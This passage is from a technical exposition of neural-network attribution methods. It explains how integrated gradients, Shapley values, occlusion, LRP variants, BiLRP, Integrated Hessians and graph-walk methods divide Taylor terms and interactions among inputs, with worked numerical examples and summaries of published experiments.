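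For the example at the origin, $T_1 = 4$, $T_2 = 0$ and $T_{\{1,2\}} = 6$. If a share $w$ of the interaction goes to $x_1$, the attributions are $4 + 6w$ and $6(1 - w)$. The definition requires only that the two shares add up to 1, so it allows $(10, 0)$, $(7, 3)$, $(4, 6)$ and everything in between. It also allows $w = 2$, which gives 16 and −6. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights depend on the case. Reporting the 6 as a joint effect of the pair avoids the choice.

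This matters more when the interactions are large. Merz and colleagues measured them in a network trained on hourly records from a bicycle-sharing scheme in Washington DC to predict the proportion of rentals by casual users. The network has three hidden layers with tanh activations, so its second derivatives exist everywhere. They calculated the terms for the network's output before the final sigmoid and averaged them at each of 99 levels of that output. With only first-order and squared terms, the expansion differed substantially from the network's output. Adding the pairwise interactions removed most of the difference, and they conclude that a model made of separate functions of each input could not describe the data accurately.

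They repeated the analysis on four trained networks and found interactions of similar overall size and shape, although the best reference point differed between networks. The fit is close partly because their procedure searches for the reference point that minimises the second-order error. The close fit also applies to averages, so the error for a single hour's prediction could be larger.

### Existing methods as allocations of Taylor terms

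In 2023, Deng and colleagues rewrote the same number of methods in a cleaner form. They expand at the baseline instead of at the data point, and describe each method by the fraction of every term that it gives to every input. They also show that one can obtain the total interaction of a set of inputs without any derivatives. If $f(x_T)$ is the output when the inputs in $T$ keep their values and all others take their baseline values, the total for the set $S$ is

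$$J(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} f(x_T) .$$

Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. For the example's two inputs, it is $f(2,3) - f(2,0) - f(0,3) + f(0,0) = 10 - 4 - 0 + 0 = 6$, the same as the interaction term. For a general function, $J(S)$ is the sum of the interactions among the inputs in $S$ at every order.

**Integrated gradients** divides a term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. Suppose input $i$ has exponent $\kappa_i$ in a term of order $K$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the term's slope with respect to $x_i$, multiplied by the displacement, is $\kappa_i \alpha^{K-1}$ times the full term. The average of $\alpha^{K-1}$ over the line is $1/K$, so input $i$ gets the fraction $\kappa_i / K$. For example, each input gets half of $x_1 x_2$, and $x_1$ gets two thirds of $x_1^2 x_2$.

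**The Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Computing it for a network involves setting all inputs to the baseline, restoring them one at a time, and recording how much each restoration changes the output. An input's attribution is the average change over all possible orders. In the example, restoring $x_1$ and then $x_2$ adds 4 and then 6, while restoring $x_2$ and then $x_1$ adds 0 and then 10. The averages are again 7 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. An interaction is zero until its last input is restored, and each input is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its inputs, whatever their exponents.

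**Occlusion** sets one input to its baseline value and takes the fall in output as that input's attribution. This gives $10 - 0 = 10$ for $x_1$ and $10 - 4 = 6$ for $x_2$. The total is 16 because removing either input removes the interaction, so each attribution includes the interaction's full value of 6.

Deng and colleagues say that **gradient×input** uses only the first-order term of each input. This is right only for terms taken at the data point, whereas their other allocations use terms taken at the baseline. For a term taken at the baseline, gradient×input credits input $i$ with $\kappa_i$ times the whole term. Integrated gradients divides this amount by the order $K$, which makes its total correct.

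**DeepLIFT Rescale** works backwards through the network layer by layer, as LRP does, but it explains differences from a baseline. At each neuron it divides the relevance in proportion to how much each input changed the neuron's weighted sum. For example, the example function can be computed as the difference between two hidden neurons that output $(2x_1 + x_2)^2/4$ and $x_2^2/4$. At $(2, 3)$ they output 12.25 and 2.25. The first neuron's weighted sum is $4 + 3 = 7$, so $x_1$ gets $\frac{4}{7}$ of 12.25, which is 7, and $x_2$ gets the other 5.25. Subtracting the second neuron's 2.25 leaves $x_2$ with 3. For a single neuron, the rule is equivalent to integrated gradients.

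LRP-αβ separates the positive and negative contributions to a neuron and redistributes relevance within each group. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive group receives relevance, and the rule becomes the one that Deng and colleagues call deep Taylor. For example, an active neuron that computes $3x_1 - 2x_2$ outputs 1 at $(1, 1)$. Its Taylor terms are 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, but this rule gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, so it wrongly assigns the −2 from $x_2$ to $x_1$.

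The allocations for DeepLIFT and LRP-αβ describe one step, from a neuron to the layer below. They are not allocations of the whole network's Taylor terms, because the relevance arriving at a neuron depends on the layers above it and therefore on the inputs. Deng and colleagues excluded these methods from their numerical tests for that reason.

### Whether principles of fair allocation settle the choice

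Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful allocation. *Low approximation error* asks a method to cover nearly all the Taylor terms, so that little remains unexplained. *No unrelated allocation* forbids giving any part of a term to an input that the term does not contain. *Complete allocation* requires the parts of each term to add up to the whole term. Their verdicts are as follows:

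| Principle | Methods that violate it |
|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Gradient×input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| No unrelated allocation | Deep Taylor, LRP-αβ, occlusion of patches |
| Complete allocation | Occlusion of single inputs, occlusion of patches, prediction difference |
| None | Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Shapley value, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel, DeepSHAP |

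LRP-ε gives the same result as gradient×input on ReLU networks, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Grad-CAM explains a classifier in terms of its last convolutional layer. Prediction difference averages occlusion over several replacement values, and expected gradients averages integrated gradients over several baselines. DeepSHAP and RevealCancel are variants of DeepLIFT that use ideas from the Shapley value.

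Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all the principles, but their attributions can still differ widely. Deng and colleagues had already shown this in 2021 with a polynomial whose terms are $x_1^3 x_2$, $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$ and $x_1 x_2^2$. At $(10, 2, 1)$ these terms equal 2,000, 200 and 40. Integrated gradients gives 1,593.3 to $x_1$ and 566.7 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives 1,086.7 to each. Most of the difference comes from $x_1^3 x_2$, which integrated gradients divides three to one between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The principles provide no reason to prefer either answer, and they would also allow a rule that gave each interaction entirely to whichever of its inputs came first alphabetically.

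Deng and colleagues consider both allocations reasonable and choose between them by analogy. If the inputs are the sums that partners invest in a business, they prefer integrated gradients, because whoever pays more deserves more. If the inputs are neighbouring pixels, they prefer the Shapley value, because a brighter pixel does not necessarily contribute more to recognising an object. The business analogy is loose, however, because integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the inputs' exponents, not their values. In $x_1^2 x_2$, for example, the input $x_1$ gets two thirds of the term even if it is 1 and $x_2$ is 100.

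The Shapley value and integrated gradients both have uniqueness theorems, so such theorems do not settle which to use. Sarpong and Commey list four requirements that only the Shapley value satisfies: the attributions add up, interchangeable inputs get the same amount, an input without effect gets zero, and the attributions of a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions. In this theorem, each input is only present or absent, which makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ interchangeable in $x_1^2 x_2$, because neither has any effect without the other. The theorems for integrated gradients apply to methods that follow a continuous path from the baseline. Choosing between the two therefore involves deciding whether the explanation concerns removing inputs or changing them gradually.

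The verdicts also depend on which principles one adopts. The 2020 and 2021 papers required an unbiased baseline, meaning one from which all inputs differ by similar amounts. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT failed that requirement, and now pass because it was dropped. Grad-CAM met every principle in 2021, because Deng and colleagues judged a first-order expansion accurate enough for the few layers it explains, but it failed in 2023 for ignoring higher orders.

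An unbiased baseline is hard to find. Adding the same constant to every pixel displaces them all equally, but Deng and colleagues note that this usually changes the output very little. They recommend averaging over baselines with small random displacements. These baselines favour neither dark nor bright pixels, but they stay close to the original picture, so the explanation covers only a small change in output. Deng and colleagues also want a baseline at which the output is much lower, and these baselines don't provide that.

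The description of a method can also depend on the expansion point. The 2021 paper classifies occlusion as a method that leaves out interactions, while the 2023 paper says that it counts them repeatedly. Both are correct, because they expand the function at different points. In an expansion at the data point, occluding $x_1$ leaves the displacement of $x_2$ at zero, so only terms in $x_1$ alone survive, and they sum to $14 - 4 = 10$. In an expansion at the baseline, the same 10 is the sum of the square term, 4, and the whole interaction, 6, which is counted again when $x_2$ is occluded.

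A more fundamental objection is that the principles sometimes require negative attributions, which Montavon and colleagues wanted to keep out of heatmaps. For the neuron that computes $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the principles require attributions of 3 and −2, so no heatmap without negative values can satisfy them. Deng and colleagues concluded in 2021 that deep Taylor and LRP-αβ are improper for attribution. That conclusion follows if each input must always be assigned its own terms. It matters less to a user who wants to see only which parts of a picture support a detection, although that user should not read the heatmap as a division of Taylor terms.

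Experiments provide modest support for the principles. Deng and colleagues used small sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits to compare the output changes predicted by the attributions with the actual changes after a perturbation. Methods that met all the principles usually had smaller errors. On VGG-16 and VGG-19, two older image classifiers, the pixels those methods ranked highest also fell inside the box around the object slightly more often on average. Deng and colleagues warn that satisfying the principles does not make an attribution ideal. The results also don't show which of the methods that satisfy all the principles is best.

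### Curvature in ReLU networks

In a plain ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so second-order terms add nothing. For example, they leave the gradient×input attribution for $\max(0, x - 1)$ at $x = 3$ at 3 instead of the correct 2. (Networks with normalisation layers do have some curvature within a region, because those layers divide activations by one another.)

The inputs of a ReLU network can still interact. For example, such a network can compute $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which outputs 2 at $(2, 3)$. With a zero baseline, the Harsanyi dividend of the two inputs is $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$, so the entire output is an interaction. But the expansion at $(2, 3)$ has only one first-order term, which gives 2 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The interaction comes from the crease along $x_1 = x_2$, where the derivatives do not exist. The Shapley value gives 1 to each input because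 it is calculated from differences between outputs, not from derivatives. Integrated gradients from zero gives 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ because the line from the origin to $(2, 3)$ never crosses the crease.

The usual remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus:

$$s_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right) .$$

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, but its second derivative concentrates in an ever narrower and taller spike around zero. The spike's height is $\beta/4$, so the second derivative at zero has no finite limit that could be assigned to the ReLU network. At any fixed distance from zero, it tends to zero. A second-order explanation of the softplus network therefore depends on $\beta$, a setting that the original network does not have.

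For example, one can expand softplus at zero and use the expansion to predict its value at $x = 1$. The prediction is $\frac{\log 2}{\beta} + \frac{1}{2}$ at first order, and the second order adds $\frac{\beta}{8}$:

| $\beta$ | Actual value at 1 | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.193 | 1.318 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.569 | 1.819 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 13.007 |

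With $\beta = 1$, the second-order term removes nearly all the error. With $\beta = 10$, it almost doubles the error, and with $\beta = 100$ it makes the prediction useless. The second-order expansion has a smaller approximation error than the first-order one close enough to the expansion point, but the table shows that its error can be larger further away. This limits the 2020 claim by Deng and colleagues that the second-order expansion has the smaller error and so should be more faithful to the model.

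The error after order $K$ is at most the largest derivative of order $K + 1$ between the two points, times the distance to the power $K + 1$, divided by $(K+1)!$. Raising the order enlarges the factorial, but the derivatives can grow just as fast. Each further derivative of softplus brings another factor of $\beta$, so the series diverges if the distance multiplied by $\beta$ is too large. The expansion of tanh at zero also diverges when the distance is too large. At 2, tanh is 0.96, but the expansions of order 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 2, −0.67, 3.60 and −3.31.

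In a 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues computed attributions from first- and second-order terms alone and compared them with the attributions that seven methods return. On a sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits, the discrepancy was 0.82% for integrated gradients, 1.18% for the Shapley value and at most 2.69% for any method. But each baseline was the original image plus random noise, and they avoided ReLU networks because jumps in the gradient could cause large errors. The results support the formulas for smooth networks and nearby baselines, but don't establish that two orders are enough for a baseline such as a black image.

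### The number of terms and ways to save cost

Even where higher-order terms are accurate, there are soon too many to compute. With $n$ inputs, the number of distinct terms of order $k$ is $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$. For 100 inputs this gives:

| Order | Terms in one input | Interaction terms | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 100 | 171,600 | 171,700 |
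| 4 | 100 | 4,421,175 | 4,421,275 |
| 5 | 100 | 91,962,420 | 91,962,520 |

As the order rises, a smaller share of the terms clearly belongs to one input. At fourth order, only 100 of the more than four million terms do, and the rest need a rule for dividing them among inputs. Higher-order explanations therefore depend increasingly on that rule, unless the interactions happen to be small.

At second order, one can often avoid computing the terms separately. The second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian matrix, $H$. With $d = x - \tilde x$ for the displacement, and an equal split of every interaction, the attribution of input $i$ up to second order is its first-order term, plus its square, plus half of each interaction that contains it. This simplifies to

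$$a_i = d_i \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x) + \frac{1}{2} (Hd)_i \right) .$$

The formula uses $H$ only through its product with $d$, and a program can compute that product without constructing $H$. It calculates the gradient, takes its dot product with $d$, and differentiates the result while holding $d$ fixed. This takes a small multiple of the time for one gradient, however many inputs there are. In the example at the origin, $Hd = (7, 2)$. Halving each entry and multiplying it by the matching displacement, 2 or 3, gives the attributions 7 and 3.

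A Hessian-vector product saves time because it sums each input's interactions instead of listing them. Multiplying $H$ by a vector that is zero everywhere except at one input shows how that input interacts with all the others. Doing this for every input recovers the full matrix, but for the 28-by-56 images in the digit experiment this would take 1,568 products per image.

Estimating only the squared terms takes less computation. We choose a vector $v$ of random signs, compute $Hv$, multiply the two entry by entry, and average the products over several choices of $v$. The interactions cancel on average, leaving the diagonal of $H$. In the example, the product is $(3, 1)$ for $v = (1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ for $v = (1, -1)$, and their average, $(2, 0)$, is exactly the diagonal. With many inputs, we can try only a small fraction of the sign patterns, so the estimate is noisy if the interactions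 are large.

The Hessian-vector product $Hd$ is zero almost everywhere in ReLU networks, and it doesn't capture terms above second order. Integrated gradients avoids both problems by using only gradients, taken at many points along the line from the root point to the input. For $\max(0, x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, with the root point at zero, the slope is 0 over the first third of the line and 1 over the rest. The average slope is $\frac{2}{3}$, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct output of 2. In practice, the method approximates the average using a finite number of points, so each explanation requires many gradient computations.

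Exact Shapley values also need no derivatives, but they require evaluating the output for every subset of the inputs, or $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, which takes roughly a million evaluations. With more inputs, users restore the inputs in randomly sampled orders, which gives approximate attributions.

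## Reporting interactions as pairs, groups and paths

Dividing an interaction among single inputs hides that the inputs acted together, which is sometimes what the user wants to know. An explanation can instead leave interactions whole and report a score for each pair, group or path. A historian who searches an archive for pages similar to a given page needs to see which part of one page matched which part of the other. A chemist may want to know which group of atoms led a model to classify a molecule as mutagenic. When a model judges whether two objects in a picture have the same shape, a heatmap of single pixels can't show which objects it compared.

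### Pairs of features in a similarity score

Many systems compare two inputs by passing each through the same network and taking the dot product of the resulting embeddings. If $\phi$ is the network, the similarity is $y(x, x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$.

For example, take the embedding $\phi(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ and the inputs $x = (2, 1)$ and $x' = (1, 3)$. Their embeddings are $(3, 1)$ and $(4, 3)$, so the similarity is $12 + 3 = 15$. Multiplying out the dot product gives

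$$y = x_1 x'_1 + x_1 x'_2 + x_2 x'_1 + 2\,x_2 x'_2 .$$

Every term contains one feature from each input, so the similarity consists entirely of interactions:

| | $x'_1 = 1$ | $x'_2 = 3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 15 |

A first-order expansion at the origin gives zero for every feature. Holding $x'$ fixed and explaining $x$ gives the row totals, 8 and 7, and holding $x$ fixed and explaining $x'$ gives the column totals, 3 and 12. But the totals don't determine which features matched, because a table with rows (3, 5) and (0, 7) has the same totals.

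Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extend this calculation to deep networks. They assume a network whose output scales in proportion to its input, such as a ReLU network without biases, and expand at $(\varepsilon x, \varepsilon x')$ for a very small $\varepsilon$. The constant term is then $\varepsilon^2 y$, the first-order terms sum to $2\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)y$, and the second-order terms sum to $(1 - \varepsilon)^2 y$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second-order terms already contain 98% of the similarity, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero they contain all of it. The score for a pair is

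$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'}\, \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_{i'}} .$$

Eberle and colleagues call this Hessian×Product. The second derivatives are nonzero, even though the network is piecewise linear, because the dot product multiplies one embedding by the other.

One can avoid computing those second derivatives directly by using gradient×input to explain $\phi_m(x)$ and $\phi_m(x')$ separately for each embedding dimension $m$. One then multiplies every attribution from the first by every attribution from the second and adds the products over all dimensions. In the example, the attributions for the first dimension are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, whose products are 2, 6, 1 and 3. For the second dimension they are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, whose only nonzero product adds 3 to the pair $x_2, x'_2$. The sums are the four entries of the table.

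Eberle and colleagues' method, BiLRP, replaces gradient×input with layer-wise relevance propagation, because gradients become noisy in deep networks. Its propagation rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and a parameter $\gamma$ sets how much. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP reduces to Hessian×Product. It conserves the similarity score in ReLU networks without biases.

BiLRP needs two passes for each embedding dimension, one for each input. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the last feature layer of VGG-16 has 8,192 dimensions, which would take 16,384 passes. Eberle and colleagues therefore used a random projection to reduce the embedding to 100 dimensions, which cuts the number of passes to 200. The result then explains the projected similarity, which approximates the original.

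They tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer by training a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. A good explanation should connect the digits that match. Hessian×Product came close to this but gave some pairs spurious negative scores, most of which BiLRP removed with $\gamma = 0.09$. The best $\gamma$ was small but above zero. Users of a real similarity model have no known correct explanations to tune $\gamma$ against.

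A second experiment provides more useful evidence because it tests a prediction drawn from the explanations. Eberle and colleagues compared pairs of face photographs using two layers of VGG-16. At layer 31 the matches concentrated on the eyes or nose, while at layer 17 they covered more of the face. This suggested that layer 31 had lost information needed to tell people apart. Linear classifiers trained on each layer supported this. On a dataset of 605 people, accuracy was 62% with layer 17 and 19% with layer 31. On another dataset of 61 people, it was 92% with layer 17 and 75% with layer 31.

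Researchers have since applied BiLRP to text. The 2025 survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* compares it with integrated Jacobians, which also multiply two tables of attributions but compute them by averaging derivatives over inputs between a reference input and the actual input.

### Integrated Hessians and cross-derivatives

For functions that are not dot products, one can integrate second derivatives along a path. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, do this by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution of input $i$, which is itself a function of all the inputs. The second divides that attribution among the inputs again. For two different inputs and a baseline $\tilde x$, the result is

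$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - \tilde x_i)(x_j - \tilde x_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\bigl(\tilde x + \alpha\beta (x - \tilde x)\bigr)\, d\alpha\, d\beta .$$

Unlike raw Hessian entries, these scores, called Integrated Hessians, use second derivatives along the whole line between the baseline and the data point and multiply them by the displacements, which turns a rate of change into an amount of output. The score of each input with itself also includes a first-order part, so the whole table sums to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$.

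The function $x_1 x_2 + x_1^2$ at $(2, 3)$, with a zero baseline and an output of 10, shows the difference:

| Score | $x_1$ with $x_1$ | $x_1$ with $x_2$ | $x_2$ with $x_1$ | $x_2$ with $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Hessian | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Taylor terms at the origin | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Integrated Hessians | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |

The product $x_1 x_2$ contributes 6 to the output, but the two pair scores from Integrated Hessians sum to only 3. The other 3 goes to the scores of each input with itself, because applying integrated gradients a second time divides the product again. Input $x_2$ therefore gets a score of 1.5 with itself, although the function has no term in $x_2$ alone. Treating the pair scores as the full interaction would underestimate it by half.

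Eberle and colleagues describe Hessian×Product as a reduced form of Integrated Hessians for the dot products that BiLRP explains. With a zero baseline, each Integrated Hessians score for a cross-pair is a quarter of the Hessian×Product score, so the two methods rank the pairs identically. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus in ReLU classifiers, so the Integrated Hessians scores depend on how smooth the softplus is.

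Detecting whether two inputs ever interact is a different task from measuring how much their interaction contributed to one output. If $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$ is zero everywhere, a smooth function $f$ is the sum of one part without $x_i$ and another without $x_j$, so the two inputs do not interact. A zero at a single point does not rule out an interaction. For example, the cross-derivative of $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is $4 x_1 x_2$, which is zero at the origin although the whole function is an interaction. A detector therefore has to evaluate the cross-derivative at many points and prevent positive and negative values from cancelling.

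*Explaining Local, Global, and Higher-Order Interactions in Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto, Kautz and Xu, 2021) uses cross-derivatives to detect interactions between two or more inputs. It also uses them in Taylor-CAM, an extension of Grad-CAM that highlights objects a network relates to each other, such as two objects it must compare to answer a question. Like Grad-CAM, Taylor-CAM combines derivatives with activations, so a strong cross-derivative between two inactive locations need not produce a high score. Taylor-CAM's maps show regions of a late layer, which are much coarser than pixels.

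### Walks through a graph

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the connections between them. Each layer updates every node's vector by adding it to its neighbours' vectors, weighted by the strength of the connections, and passing the sum through a small network. Because the connections are used in every layer, the output contains products of several connection strengths. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that an attribution to the nodes' initial vectors may miss what a node does in later layers.

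Schnake and colleagues instead expand the output with respect to the connections. In a network with $T$ such layers and no biases, multiplying every connection by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^T$. If all connections are close to zero at the expansion point, only the terms of order $T$ remain, and each is a product of $T$ connections. They then divide these terms into walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the calculation, and it also records the order in which the network used the connections.

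Suppose a graph has two nodes, A and B, with initial values 1 and 3. Each node connects to itself with strength 1 and to the other with strength 0.5. After one layer, A has the value $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ and B has $0.5 + 3 = 3.5$. The output is A's value after a second layer, which is $2.5 + 1.75 = 4.25$.

The nested calculation starts at the output. It assigns 2.5 to the last connection from A and 1.75 to the last connection from B, and then divides each of these amounts among the connections in the layer below:

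| Walk | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A → A → A | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| B → A → A | 3 × 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| A → B → A | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B → B → A | 3 × 1 × 0.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the scores by starting node gives 1.25 to A and 3 to B. But removing B lowers the output by 3.25, because it also removes the walk from A through B and back. The walk scores predict this drop correctly if we add the scores of every walk except the first, which is the only one that avoids B.

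With gradient×input at every step, this procedure computes the Taylor terms exactly, and Schnake and colleagues call it GNN-GI. GNN-LRP uses relevance propagation at every step instead. It does not equal a particular Taylor expansion of the whole network, and they justify it by a separate expansion at each neuron.

Both methods need one forward and backward pass per walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. In a graph of 20 nodes, each connected to itself and three others, there are 1,280 walks through three layers, 81,920 through six and about 21 million through ten. Schnake and colleagues treated VGG-16 as a graph network on a grid of image positions and recorded only where each walk entered and left a block of layers. They also computed many walks in parallel, which reduced the work to 49 backward passes per block.

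They compared the explanations by adding and removing nodes. In the activation task, they started from an empty graph and repeatedly added the node that, according to the explanation, would raise the output most. The score is the average output as nodes are added, so higher is better. In the pruning task, they started from the full graph and repeatedly removed the node that, according to the explanation, would matter least. The score is the average change in output, so lower is better. For walk-based methods, the predicted output of a partial graph is the sum of all the walks inside it.

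| Network | Task | Node scores from LRP | GNN-GI | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | Activation | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| Sentiment of sentences | Pruning | 21.16 | 20.72 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| Dipole moment of molecules | Activation | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Dipole moment of molecules | Pruning | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
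| VGG-16 | Activation | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |
| VGG-16 | Pruning | 6.67 | 7.78 | 6.05 | – | 11.47 |

GNNExplainer searches for a set of connections that keeps the output high. Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP "systematically the best method", but GNNExplainer beat it at activating the sentiment network. The dipole results give the clearest evidence for walks. Gradient×input and LRP are equivalent on that network, so the node scores and walk scores use the same propagation rule, and the walks do better on both tasks. On VGG-16, GNN-GI did worse than node scores from LRP, so the harm from using a noisy rule outweighed the benefit of reporting walks.

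The walks also helped reveal flaws in the sentiment network. In one sentence, the network used the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative evidence. It also misclassified a sarcastic sentence as positive because the relevant walks joined only neighbouring words.

### Sums over walks and normalised relevance

Users often want the total relevance of a group of nodes rather than a list of walks. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute this total without listing the walks. They add up the relevance arriving at each node of the group before passing it down, just as $(a + b)(c + d)$ gives the sum of four products with a single multiplication. For ten fully connected nodes and six layers, this replaces ten million walks with 600 transfers between nodes, and the number of transfers grows linearly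 with depth.

They also define a total that includes walks leaving the group, weighted less for each step outside, and report that this total ranks nodes better. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the sums with maxima to find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time. The search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes, each of which contains many neurons.

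*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extended walks to neurons in any network. The relevance of a walk is the output neuron's relevance multiplied by the share that each neuron on the walk passes to the next one down. The relevances of all walks sum to 1, and the relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of the relevances of the walks through it. One can also use these sums to answer logical questions. For instance, the combined relevance of the walks that touch node B is the total minus that of the walks avoiding B, or 3.25 out of 4.25 in the example above.

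Xiong and colleagues prove that dividing any set of walk scores by their total gives the framework's normalised relevance if, within each layer, the shares passed on by every neuron add up to the same positive constant. Most common LRP rules meet this condition, at least approximately, but LRP-ε doesn't, because the constant it adds to each denominator absorbs a larger fraction of the relevance at neurons with small weighted sums.

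For example, suppose two neurons each receive half of the relevance and have weighted sums of 9 and 1. With an unusually large $\varepsilon$ of 1, they pass on 90% and 50% of what they received. The walks through them sum to 0.45 and 0.25, and dividing by the total of 0.70 gives 0.64 and 0.36. The two neurons now have unequal relevance, although the layer above gave them equal amounts. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by normalising the shares at each neuron, which keeps both at 0.5. Their method requires only that each neuron's unnormalised shares have a positive sum, but it also hides how much relevance the original rule lost.

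To test scores for pairs of neurons in different layers, they ran the network with both neurons, without the first, without the second, and without both, then combined the four outputs in the same way as the Harsanyi dividend. In a small digit classifier with 97.71% accuracy, the result had a correlation of 0.947 with the normalised relevance of pairs. The correlation fell to 0.447 for groups of three neurons in three layers. For pairs of channels in VGG-16 it was 0.528, compared with 0.001 or less for the sum of the channels' separate LRP scores. When they grouped positions in each VGG-16 layer into eight clusters, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.399 and 0.332. None of the baselines was designed to measure interactions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a strong competitor.

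### Interactions in language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply activations together in their attention layers, so we should expect interactions between tokens. But a table with two tokens per entry does not always measure these interactions. For example, *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) holds a transformer's attention weights, normalisation statistics and activation ratios fixed at their values for one input, which makes the whole model a linear map. It stores this map as an array with four indices, which can be reduced to a token-by-token table.

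Each entry in that table gives the contribution of one input token to the output at one position. "High-order" in the paper's title refers to the number of indices, not the order of a Taylor expansion. For the phrase "not good", the table shows how much each word contributed to the output, but it has no entry for their joint effect. The explanation also leaves out how the attention weights depend on the words, because those weights are held fixed.

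Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, measured interactions between neurons while developing a method that steers models by changing a small number of neurons. They used a first-order expansion to pick the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 (3B) that should most raise the score of the correct French translation. Changing some of these neurons lowered it instead. When they changed two neurons in different layers, the best strength differed between the two. They considered computing the higher-order terms for thousands of neurons infeasible, so their method accounts for interactions in practice by re-estimating the effects after every adjustment, without producing a table of interactions.

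### Checking a table of pair scores

A reader can add up a full table and compare the sum with the output. For BiLRP on a network with biases, any difference is the part of the similarity that the pairs don't explain. The check is uninformative for a normalised measure, because the scores sum to 1 by construction. Even a correct sum doesn't show which pairs are right, as we saw with the two tables that had identical row and column totals.

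Published tables are rarely complete. Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pixel pairs, and pooling them into patches of 8 by 8 pixels still leaves 65,536. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which uses BiLRP to look for flawed similarity models, pools pixels this way and leaves out entries close to zero. Scores of 4 and −4 pooled into the same cell cancel out. Small omitted entries can also add up. If the similarity is 100, 60,000 omitted entries averaging 0.0005 would account for 30 of it.

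Checking an individual pair requires access to the model. In the dot-product example, the similarity is 15 with all features present, 7 without $x_1$, 3 without $x'_2$ and 1 without either. The joint effect is $15 - 7 - 3 + 1 = 6$, which matches the table. With a nonlinear embedding, the joint effect can differ from the Hessian×Product score. One example is the similarity between $\phi(x) = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$ and a second input with a single feature and an embedding of 1. Hessian×Product assigns 3 to the pair containing $x_1$, but removing the features gives a joint effect of 2, because the ReLU stops the embedding from going below zero when $x_1$ is removed.

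For similarity models this test takes little computation, since the network processes the two inputs separately. If each image has 256 patches, the test requires embeddings of the two original images and 512 altered ones. Dot products of these 514 embeddings then give the joint effect of each of the 65,536 patch pairs. This shortcut isn't available for graph networks or pairs of neurons, where each pair needs its own run of the model with both members removed.

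## Applying the expansion layer by layer

Searching for a root of an entire deep network is slow, and the nearest root may be an adversarial image. Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) avoids this search by expanding each neuron separately. A ReLU neuron has only two linear pieces, one where it is inactive and one where it is active, so a short formula gives its root points, and a first-order expansion within the active piece leaves no remainder. DTD then chains these expansions from the output back to the inputs to explain the whole network.

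### From the output to the inputs

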